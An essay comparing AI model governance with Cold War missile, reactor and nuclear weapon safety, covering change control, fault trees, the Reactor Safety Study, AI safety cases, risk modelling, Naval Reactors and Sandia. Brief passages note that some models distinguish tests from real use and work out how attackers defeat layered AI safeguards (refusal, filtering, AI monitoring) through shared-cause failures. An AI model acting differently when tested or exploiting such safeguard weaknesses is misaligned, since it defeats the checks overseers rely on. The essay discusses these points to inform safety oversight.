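Missile engineers could trace on drawings which components used a 7-volt supply. No equivalent drawing shows which of an AI model's behaviours will change after retraining, so a change board would have to rely much more on repeating tests.

*RADE* (2026) proposes giving the old and new versions of an AI system the same requests and measuring how often the outcome differs, for example because one version answers and the other refuses. If the outcome differs for 150 of 10,000 requests, the "behavioral drift" is 1.5 per cent, and people can examine those 150 differences, some of which may be improvements. The measure misses cases in which both versions answer but the new answer is more dangerous, so testers must also check what the answers say.

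*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends that a company adopting a new model first test it with the old instructions, and only then change the instructions and test again. Otherwise the company can't tell which change caused a problem. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when a model changes materially, testers can often reuse their tasks and scoring methods but need new evidence about the model's outputs.

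#### When a changed model needs new tests

Companies that follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must complete a full risk management process before they release a new model that poses systemic risks, and before they make a significant update to an existing one, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

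Much then depends on what counts as "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promises to repeat its risk assessment when "components are significantly modified" but does not say how much allowance it makes for improvements after training. Anthropic (2025) did at least set conditions for extending its risk analysis of Opus 4 to other models. It applied them and decided that the analysis also covered the updated Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

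Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has separate rules for released and internal models. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from pursuing harmful aims in high-stakes settings or from automating research.

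The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that judgment, so staff may already have been using the model for some time. The company can also change its own timetable. In 2024 it finished a set of tests three days late and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It argued, reasonably, that rushed tests were of lower quality, but no outsider had to approve the change.

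Internal use matters because many models are used mostly inside the companies that develop them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company did not intend to release. The Next Web adds that the model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. A rule that applies only to models about to be released would not cover it.

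Anthropic says that its Claude models write a large majority of the code that goes into its production software. This is a form of concurrency, because an undiscovered fault in one of the models could spread into the company's tools and later models before testing is complete. The company might then have to recheck all of that code, much as the Air Force had to go back to finished missiles and bases.

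A board would do better to review only changes that retrain the model, give it new permissions or remove a safeguard, because reviewing every change at a laboratory would bring work to a halt. Automatic tests could handle small changes, such as rewording an instruction. In an emergency, staff should be able to add a safeguard immediately and explain it to the board afterwards. An overseer could check whether the board had ever refused or delayed a change.

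#### Changes to the rules themselves

The baseline also includes each company's safety framework, which sets out when the company will test its models. Companies revise these frameworks often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the published frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even vaguely.

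Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 per cent of these changes unclear, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In nine cases, a company replaced a document without changing the version number.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the first round of classification, Zhu alone reviewed its work, and only seven companies had more than one numbered version to compare. The difference between the strict and lenient figures shows how much depends on judgment, but even the lower figure means readers would miss almost a third of the changes.

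California requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that follow the European code must send each update to the AI Office. Neither set of rules requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu recommends requiring one, because a company can give a good reason for a revision without mentioning everything it changed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, so the extra work for other companies would probably be small.

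## Analysing how accidents happen and how much risk to accept

A missile built exactly to its drawings can still explode. The Atlas F, a version of the Atlas that the Air Force kept in underground silos, entered service in 1962. Leveson writes that within eighteen months after the fleet became operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing.

The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, but its early missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the missile losses to faults in design, operations and management. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was assigned to look for dangers that arose from how these parts interacted.

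### The end of "fly-fix-fly"

Aircraft engineers called their habit of correcting faults as they appeared "fly-fix-fly". O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* explains that this worked best with slow, low-flying aircraft. It did not suit nuclear weapons or space flight, where the first accident could be catastrophic.

The Air Force already had a system safety office by then, so the Atlas F explosions strengthened the case for an existing discipline. The Minuteman missile contracts were the first to require system safety, and in the same decade the Defense Department issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, which it still uses in revised form. NASA copied much of the military's approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

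System safety differs from reliability engineering, which tries to stop components from failing. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost although every component worked as specified. The loss came from how the sensors in its landing legs interacted with the software that shut down its engines. Reliability can even make an accident worse. A stronger tank bursts less often, but if it holds gas at a higher pressure, it does more damage when it bursts.

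Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety while working out the concept, the requirements and the basic layout. An inspector who first sees the finished product has therefore missed most of the chances to make it safer cheaply.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

A Defense Department page, *System Safety*, lists eight elements in the current version of the standard, MIL-STD-882E. Suppose engineers are designing a silo where a crew will load liquid oxygen into a missile. They might apply the eight elements like this:

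1. **Plan.** They write down how they will look for hazards and who will do it.
2. **Identify the hazards.** A leaking hose could let oxygen collect near the fuel.
3. **Assess the risk.** They judge how likely a fire is and how much harm it would do.
4. **List possible remedies.** They could choose a propellant that needs no loading, add a valve that closes by itself, install an alarm or keep people out of the silo.
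5. **Reduce the risk.** They remove the hazard if they can, because protection added later usually costs more and works less well.
6. **Verify.** They test whether the remedy works.
7. **Accept what remains.** An official with the proper authority accepts the remaining risk on the record.
8. **Keep managing it.** They repeat the analysis when the design or its use changes, which is easier if configuration control has kept the records accurate.

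Minuteman's solid fuel removed this particular hazard, and Johnson writes that the launch-site explosions of 1960 helped spur the missile's development.

The seventh step makes somebody answerable for the risk. An earlier version of the standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), requires staff to report the remaining risk to the appropriate authority, who must accept it. Under the Air Force's current practice for aircraft, which Mehringer describes in *System safety from a discipline perspective*, the decision belongs to the programme manager, a more senior programme executive or the head of acquisition for the whole service, depending on how serious the risk is. The people who will use the aircraft must also agree.

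All three officials also have to worry about a schedule and a budget, which gives them a reason to accept a risk instead of paying to remove it. The Air Force still has about 30 serious accidents a year linked to its systems or their maintenance, at a cost of some $230 million. These figures do not show how many accidents system safety has prevented.

The standard also requires engineers to assess hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*. But it governs defence programmes, so it does not apply to an AI model that a laboratory develops for the public.

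### What testing can prove

Ramo-Wooldridge's target of 90 per cent success in test flights meant that each of four subsystems would have to work about 97.5 per cent of the time. Checking this by flying missiles would have taken a discouragingly large number of flights.

Suppose a missile works 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it succeeds ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so ten straight successes would not show that its reliability is above 90 per cent. The chance of 22 straight successes is just under 10 per cent. Engineers who see 22 successes and no failures can therefore say with 90 per cent confidence that the missile's reliability is at least 90 per cent.

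Showing a reliability of R with confidence C requires ln(1 − C) / ln(R) tests, rounded up, all without a failure.

| Reliability to be shown | Tests without a failure, at 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 22 |
| 97.5 per cent | 91 |
| 99 per cent | 230 |
| 99.99 per cent | 23,025 |

If one test fails, the first figure rises from 22 flights to 38. Raising the required confidence to 95 per cent increases the second from 91 to 119. Even 91 flights would have used more missiles than the entire Atlas F fleet contained.

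Ground tests of components avoided this problem, because engineers could put many copies of a relay on a vibration table or in a vacuum chamber without losing a missile. Failure statistics from the mid-1950s also supported testing components. Johnson reports that electronic parts such as vacuum tubes, wires and relays caused two-thirds of the failures, while about 20 per cent were mechanical, mostly hydraulic leaks. Ramo-Wooldridge allotted each part of the missile a permitted level of unreliability and wrote it into the specification.

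Multiplying the reliabilities of the components gives the reliability of the whole missile only if the parts fail independently and the test conditions resemble a real flight. If heat from the engine ruins a relay that passed every bench test, the calculation will overstate the missile's reliability.

### A small fault tree

Engineers on the Minuteman missile used fault trees to work out how component failures could combine. An analyst starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes. If any one cause is enough, the analyst joins the causes with an "or" and adds their probabilities, subtracting any overlap. If several failures must happen together, the analyst joins them with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

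Take a nuclear reactor with two backup cooling pumps, each of which fails once in every 100 times that operators need it. The tree looks like this:

- The reactor gets no backup cooling if
  - one cause disables both pumps, **or**
  - pump A fails for its own reasons **and** pump B fails for its own reasons.

If the pumps never share a cause of failure, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from something that also disables the other, such as a mistake that the same mechanic made on both. The calculation becomes:

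- Shared cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- Separate causes: 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.00009
- Total: about 0.00059, or once in 1,700 demands

The reactor loses its backup cooling about six times as often as the simple calculation predicted. A third identical pump would help very little. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing backup cooling to one in a million, but if the shared causes would also disable the third pump, the chance is still about one in 2,000. The owner would do better to buy a different kind of pump and have somebody else maintain it.

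Failures with a shared cause are a real problem at nuclear plants. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

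### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had wanted to calculate the chance of a major accident since the early 1950s. General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, tried in 1953 and found after eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. Its engineers had trouble imagining every way a reactor could fail. They also knew too little about statistics, and the company's statisticians knew too little about reactors.

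In 1965, another attempt to estimate reactor risk produced absurd results. A contractor put a reactor's chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish the work.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the commission, asked to see it. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that the data might be too poor for accurate results. Stephen Hanauer, the commission's technical adviser, thought they might have to learn by trying.

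#### Method and results

About 60 people worked on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, which took three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it came out, the new commission had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator.

The team combined fault trees with event trees, which run forward from an initial failure. An event tree might start with a broken pipe, then branch on whether the emergency cooling works and whether the containment building holds. The team used the fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail, based on data on pumps, pipes, valves and human mistakes. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the two backup pumps described above fail once in 1,700 demands, that path leads to a melted core about once in 1.7 million years. The team estimated the chance of each path and combined the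 estimates. It then calculated the effects on people for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population.

| Event | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| The core of a given reactor melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| A core melts at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| An accident at one of 100 reactors soon kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 1 million |
| A given person living near a reactor dies in an accident there | 1 in 5 billion |

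The executive summary said that a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city was about as likely as an accident among 100 reactors killing that many. It said the nuclear probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had included every accident, but thought it had probably not missed one that would change the total much. The team left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

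The operating record was too short to confirm these estimates. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the same arithmetic as for missiles, they would have needed about 46,000 to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the chance was no higher than one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

#### Two reviews

The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff reviewed the draft of the Reactor Safety Study. Muntzing reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that they found some of the calculations of harm optimistic but were "in substantial agreement" with the conclusion that the risk was very low.

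Outside reviewers criticised the final version much more harshly. Representative Morris Udall complained that it gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but were sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

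Their reasons were that the data were often thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team had not dealt adequately with failures that share a cause. They also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. The calculations were also so hard to follow that other experts could not check them properly.

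Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. The team had already used it to find that a check valve problem was the main contributor to the chance of a melted core in one type of reactor, and the problem had since been dealt with at the affected reactors. The reviewers advised that where data were lacking, analysts should map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to put numbers on what they could not quantify. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a melted core was far below the limit set by experience.

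The commission accepted the criticism. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and told Congress, in a statement from its chairman (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

#### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, but the controls indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped, the operators turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The public did not receive a significant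 dose of radiation.

The accident supported part of Rasmussen's work. Regulators had worried mainly about large pipe breaks, but the study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than people thought. It had also predicted that the containment building would hold in an accident like this. The regulator had been slow to act on the findings about leaks and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and rules did not reflect them.

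The accident also supported the reviewers' warning that no list of possible accidents can be complete. Rasmussen's team had studied a reactor of a different design, and Bartel notes that the team's trees had no branch in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps.

The accident is some reason to think the estimate of one in 20,000 was too low, but a single accident cannot settle the question. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melting in the 300 or so reactor-years that the reviewers had counted was about 1.5 per cent. A 1990 study of five plants, with 15 more years of data, produced similar results and found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen had.

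### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have borrowed a related method, the safety case. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, and gives the evidence for each step. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

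Many safety cases have three layers, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model does not know enough (an "inability" argument) or that safeguards would stop the model from helping (a "control" argument). Test results would be the evidence for either. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the whole document.

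Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in the safety of critical systems, think AI researchers have copied the form of safety cases without enough of the substance. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of the choices its designers made, and tests are only part of the evidence. The critics warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

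This criticism is fair where developers could have made a different choice earlier, for example by changing the training data so the model learned less about biological weapons. It is weaker where nobody knows which choice would have made the model safer. Missile engineers could replace a valve with a better one, but AI developers often have to train a model to find out how it behaves.

A worked example from August 2026 shows how useful it can be to list an argument's weaknesses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case whose main claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. The paper acknowledges in its table of objections that nobody has derived this number or assessed how confident a reader should be that the system meets it.

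A developer could run the roughly 23,000 tests that such a target requires, but the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Real users include people trying to defeat the safeguards, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

### What AI analysts cannot yet count

Other researchers want to estimate the risk itself, as Rasmussen did. One of the main proposals is the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts choose a scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack companies' computers. They estimate how often such attacks begin, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They use historical data to estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much a model with certain test scores would change each number.

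Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 20 per cent, the expected damage rises to $30 million. The real method uses ranges instead of single numbers and runs many simulations to show how the uncertainties combine.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers this work to be at an early stage compared with other dangerous industries. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who brought together 22 experts for a workshop, give the fullest account of its problems in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Three of the gaps they describe also troubled reactor analysts, and all three are worse for AI.

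#### Failure rates

Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed, but AI analysts have none of the catastrophes they are trying to estimate, and near misses are poorly documented. Even the usual databases of ordinary cyberattacks seldom include whether the attackers used AI.

Analysts therefore depend on expert judgment, but few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have asked AI models to play the part of the experts. This costs little, and the answers sometimes agree well with those of human experts. It is also circular, because the models giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

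#### Independence

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their numbers as independent, and that analysts can rarely justify this assumption. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating how each pair of numbers is related quickly becomes impractical, because five numbers have 10 pairs and ten numbers have 45.

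AI safeguards have the same problem as the backup pumps. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and have another AI model monitor the conversation. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, all three miss one in a million. But if 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as an unusual way of wording the request, all three miss about one in 2,000. Attackers also search for these weaknesses, and one who could make 1,000 separate attempts at those odds would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting through.

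The same setting switched off both Anthropic's filters and the logs that might have revealed they were missing, so the two failures had a shared cause.

#### A complete list of hazards

Reactor analysts had a great advantage because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Rasmussen's team could therefore ask what might melt the fuel and work back from there. AI models have no single event that every serious accident must involve. Analysts have to choose a few scenarios from a very large number, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

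### Using the analysis without trusting the total

Leveson argues that analysts should identify hazards before they try to quantify risk. Early in a design, rough judgments about likelihood are usually enough to decide what to fix. A calculation that leaves out design errors or bad management can make people complacent and draw their attention to the causes that are easy to quantify. Leveson adds that engineers who know enough about a design error to estimate its probability would do better to remove it.

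Jackson and colleagues favour numerical estimates more than Leveson does, but they agree that building a risk model is useful before anyone fills in the probabilities. Building one makes people state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing and which steps in an attack are hardest for the attacker. They also suggest comparing several models of the same risk. Two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

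The reactor study supports this view. The commission stopped trusting the total, but the check valve still needed fixing, and small leaks still mattered more than regulators had assumed. However, a ranking can also mislead if it omits the worst hazard, and an official cannot tell from it whether the best available safeguards are good enough to release a model.

#### Thresholds

That decision requires a limit on acceptable risk. A usable limit specifies the harm, its probability and the period, such as less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 50 people. Governments have set numerical limits for some dangers, including nuclear weapon accidents.

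Current AI rules are less specific. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to model and estimate their risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. Companies' own thresholds often depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help from a model to someone trying to do harm), which two honest reviewers could apply differently.

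*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) proposes treating some events as categorically unacceptable and requiring firm guarantees against them, while using probabilities for everything else. This would avoid arguments about tiny probabilities for the worst outcomes. However, someone would still have to show that a guarantee holds for a system whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

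An official could reasonably refuse a release based on an estimate that covers only some of the hazards, but should not approve one on that basis alone. Suppose the risk limit is one in 10,000 and analysts find that two well-understood scenarios add up to one in 1,000. If those figures are sound, the model is over the limit, and adding the missing scenarios can only raise the total. If the two scenarios instead add up to one in 100,000, the analysts have not shown that the model is safe enough, because the missing scenarios could still push the total over the limit.

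## Inspecting the work and stopping it when necessary

Enforcing a risk limit requires someone to check what the engineers are really doing and someone who can halt the work. In the American nuclear programmes, Naval Reactors had the expertise and authority to do this, but the weapon safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the arming and firing systems of nuclear bombs, had only the expertise. In 1974 they first asked the government to take older weapons off alert, and the argument lasted until 1990.

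### How Rickover ran Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover held one post in the Navy, which ordered the submarines, and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the reactors and owned their fuel. If Navy officers objected to one of his decisions, he could often make it as an official of the commission. His successors have also held two posts. The current director, Admiral William Houston, is also a deputy administrator of the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

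By law, the office is responsible for naval reactors from research to disposal, and for choosing, training and assigning the people who run them. A small headquarters staff directs the laboratories, shipyards and suppliers. According to a Department of Energy budget document, the office writes and enforces its own safety standards.

Rickover posted representatives at the contractors' laboratories and shipyards. They reported directly to his headquarters, so a shipyard manager could not soften or delay bad news before it reached someone who could act on it.

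In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during a dockside test of the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had installed ordinary welded pipe where the design required seamless pipe, and it could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover made the yard replace all the suspect piping, although this delayed the submarine's first voyage.

He also made the reactors easier to inspect. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) describes his demand for simple, conservative designs, thorough tests, written procedures and leaders who understood their plants in depth.

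The office kept influence over the ships after the contractors had delivered them because it controlled training. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the director told senators that the programme trains every nuclear operator in the fleet and that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. He led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025. Engineers also examine used reactor cores and compare their performance with the designers' predictions. Houston warned that without these examinations the Navy might have to restrict how it operates its ships when problems arise.

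After Rickover left in early 1982, an executive order gave future directors a term of eight years. A director who expects to stay that long will probably have to deal with the results of his decisions, and his superiors cannot easily replace him over a decision they dislike. Rickover had no such guarantee and depended on allies in Congress, who helped keep him in his post long after the normal retirement age.

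### The safety record and the objections

At the end of 2024 the programme was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. Its ships had travelled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* gives newer Navy totals of 7,700 reactor-years and 178 million miles. No reactor accident has led to a death at sea, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026).

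The operating time is more informative than the mileage. For 7,700 reactor-years without a fatal reactor accident, the arithmetic used for missile tests gives 90 per cent confidence that the chance of one is below about one in 3,300 per reactor-year. This is good evidence of safety, but it could not confirm a claim that the chance is one in a million.

The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968. It attributed neither loss to a reactor accident, but the Thresher's reactor probably shut down during the emergency, leaving the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface.

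Critics said that the programme depended too much on Rickover, who chose its people himself and tolerated little interference. But Naval Reactors has now operated longer without him than with him, which suggests that other people could apply his methods.

Rickover's long tenure brought him close to the contractors. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines. Rickover denied that the gifts had affected his decisions.

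Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because much of the technical detail is classified and outsiders mostly have to trust the programme's own account of its safety. The programme has published environmental reports every year since the 1960s, but it writes them itself.

Rickover also settled early on reactors cooled by pressurised water. The Navy tried liquid sodium in the submarine Seawolf, but the system leaked and Rickover replaced it. With one basic design, engineers could apply what they learned on one ship to the next, but they had less chance to find out whether another design was better. The choice also affected civilian power, because Shippingport, the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States, began operating in 1957 with technology from naval reactors.

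### Sandia's engineers and the Goldsboro accident

Sandia belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons complex, while the armed services held most of the finished weapons and decided how to deploy them. Sandia's engineers took part in the services' safety reviews. In most of these reviews, the Sandia representative was the only person with technical training, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history by the engineer who led much of the safety work.

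The services did not always welcome the help. Sandia's staff developed devices to keep a missile's warhead from arming until they sensed that the missile was in flight, and called them "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that obtained and published Stevens's history.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell to the ground. One bomb opened its parachute, started its battery, and went through most of the normal arming sequence. Sandia's investigators found that it did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe".

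Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb safer in such an accident, and kits for installing it were on their way to the Air Force. After the crash, the military withdrew that type of bomb from deployment until the modification was installed. As far as Stevens knew, nobody had a procedure for checking whether such modifications reached the weapons on time.

Two more B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed, one at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and one near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion.

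#### The 1968 criteria

A typical safety requirement of the time limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million. It was unclear whether the limit applied to each weapon, each year or the entire stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that this could be embarrassing. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that at least one would explode was about one in 100.

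In March 1968 Walske issued separate limits for two kinds of conditions before launch:

- **Normal storage and use:** one in a billion over the lifetime of a weapon.
- **Accidents, such as a fire or crash:** one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit implies a total risk of about one in 100,000, which Stevens describes as probably acceptable. Walske understood from the laboratories that the new limits would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

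Nobody could confirm the accident limit by experiment, because that would take about 2.3 million accidents without an explosion. So Sandia needed a design whose behaviour in a fire or crash its engineers could predict from a few simple principles. The limits applied only to new weapons, so nobody had to change the ones already in service.

#### A weapon that fails safely

In 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new safety department. He recruited about half a dozen engineers and set them the goal of making weapons safer by orders of magnitude within two years, or disbanding. The design that came out of Sandia's work between 1968 and 1972 had three main parts:

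- **A barrier** surrounds the parts that fire the detonators and keeps stray electricity away from them.
- **A strong link** is a switch that lets power through the barrier. It closes only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- **A weak link** is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode. Heat destroys it before the barrier or the strong link fails.

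Engineers place the two links close together so that the same fire reaches both. A shared cause of failure is dangerous in a reactor's backup pumps, but it helps here because a fire hot enough to threaten the strong link has already disabled the weapon.

Older bombs could respond to a plain 28-volt signal, and many wires in an aircraft carry 28 volts. A fire could also char a circuit board until current flowed where it should not.

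The B61-5 bomb was the first weapon with the new safety hardware, but the Air Force's ageing F-4 aircraft could not send the coded pulses in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when crews loaded the bomb, so the bomb stood on alert without one of its two main protections against an accidental explosion. Stevens had suggested that crews send the pulses later, when they entered the codes that unlocked the bomb for use. He could take his objection to more senior officials but could not overrule the Air Force.

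### Sixteen years of briefings

By the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft were too dangerous in an accident. Some were on quick reaction alert, loaded on aircraft ready to take off within minutes. Peurifoy wanted to put the new safety parts into the old bombs.

| Date | What Sandia did | Response |
|---|---|---|
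| February 1974 | Briefed its own senior managers | Some were indifferent and two vice presidents objected |
| April 1974 | Briefed General Ernest Graves, who ran the civilian weapons programme | He listened but offered no support |
| November 1974 | Sent Graves a formal letter from Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president | Officials asked for detailed studies of each weapon |
| February 1988 | Invited the Nuclear Weapon Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, to a briefing | No reply |
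| Early 1989 | Sent a letter from Sandia's president to the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme | No reply |

The vice presidents who objected in 1974 said refitting the bombs would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes. They also thought it would waste money on weapons that newer ones would soon replace.

The Fowler letter recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over ten years and replacing four others. It also recommended that, until then, the government keep the weapons on alert only for missions that were "absolutely required for national security reasons".

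Donald Cotter, Walske's successor, had technical knowledge. He had worked at Sandia and helped establish its approach to safety reviews. When Sandia's engineers showed him and Graves weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, both men reportedly became very angry. According to the National Security Archive, officials saw the presentation as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

Sandia's staff kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it. The government studied the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976 and later began an improvement programme. In 1985 a presidential task group was unhappy that carrying out the programme had taken more than five years.

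#### What finally changed the decision

The decisive dispute was about the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. In 1988 an outside panel led by Gordon Moe, a defence contractor, told the Energy Department that attention to safety had waned. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing, and offered to raise the matter with the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins. Moe then briefed Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney.

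Even then the missiles stayed on alert. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned. In late May the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had decided not to remove the missiles. About two weeks later Cheney ordered the Air Force to unload them temporarily. A joint study using fault trees confirmed in July that the weapon was not safe enough, and Cheney made the order permanent in December.

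Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the decision. The National Security Archive mentions the directors' testimony, Glenn's interest and the newspaper. Stevens calls it "nonsense" that the directors brought the decision about and says they were unprepared for the questions. He stresses Moe's persistence, Glenn's chance visit and the leak to the press. The easing of the Cold War probably also helped by making it less important to keep the missiles on alert.

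Stevens took part in many of these arguments and admits that others could interpret them differently. The joint study is a good reason to think Sandia was right about the danger, although those who delayed can point out that no American weapon has accidentally exploded with a nuclear yield.

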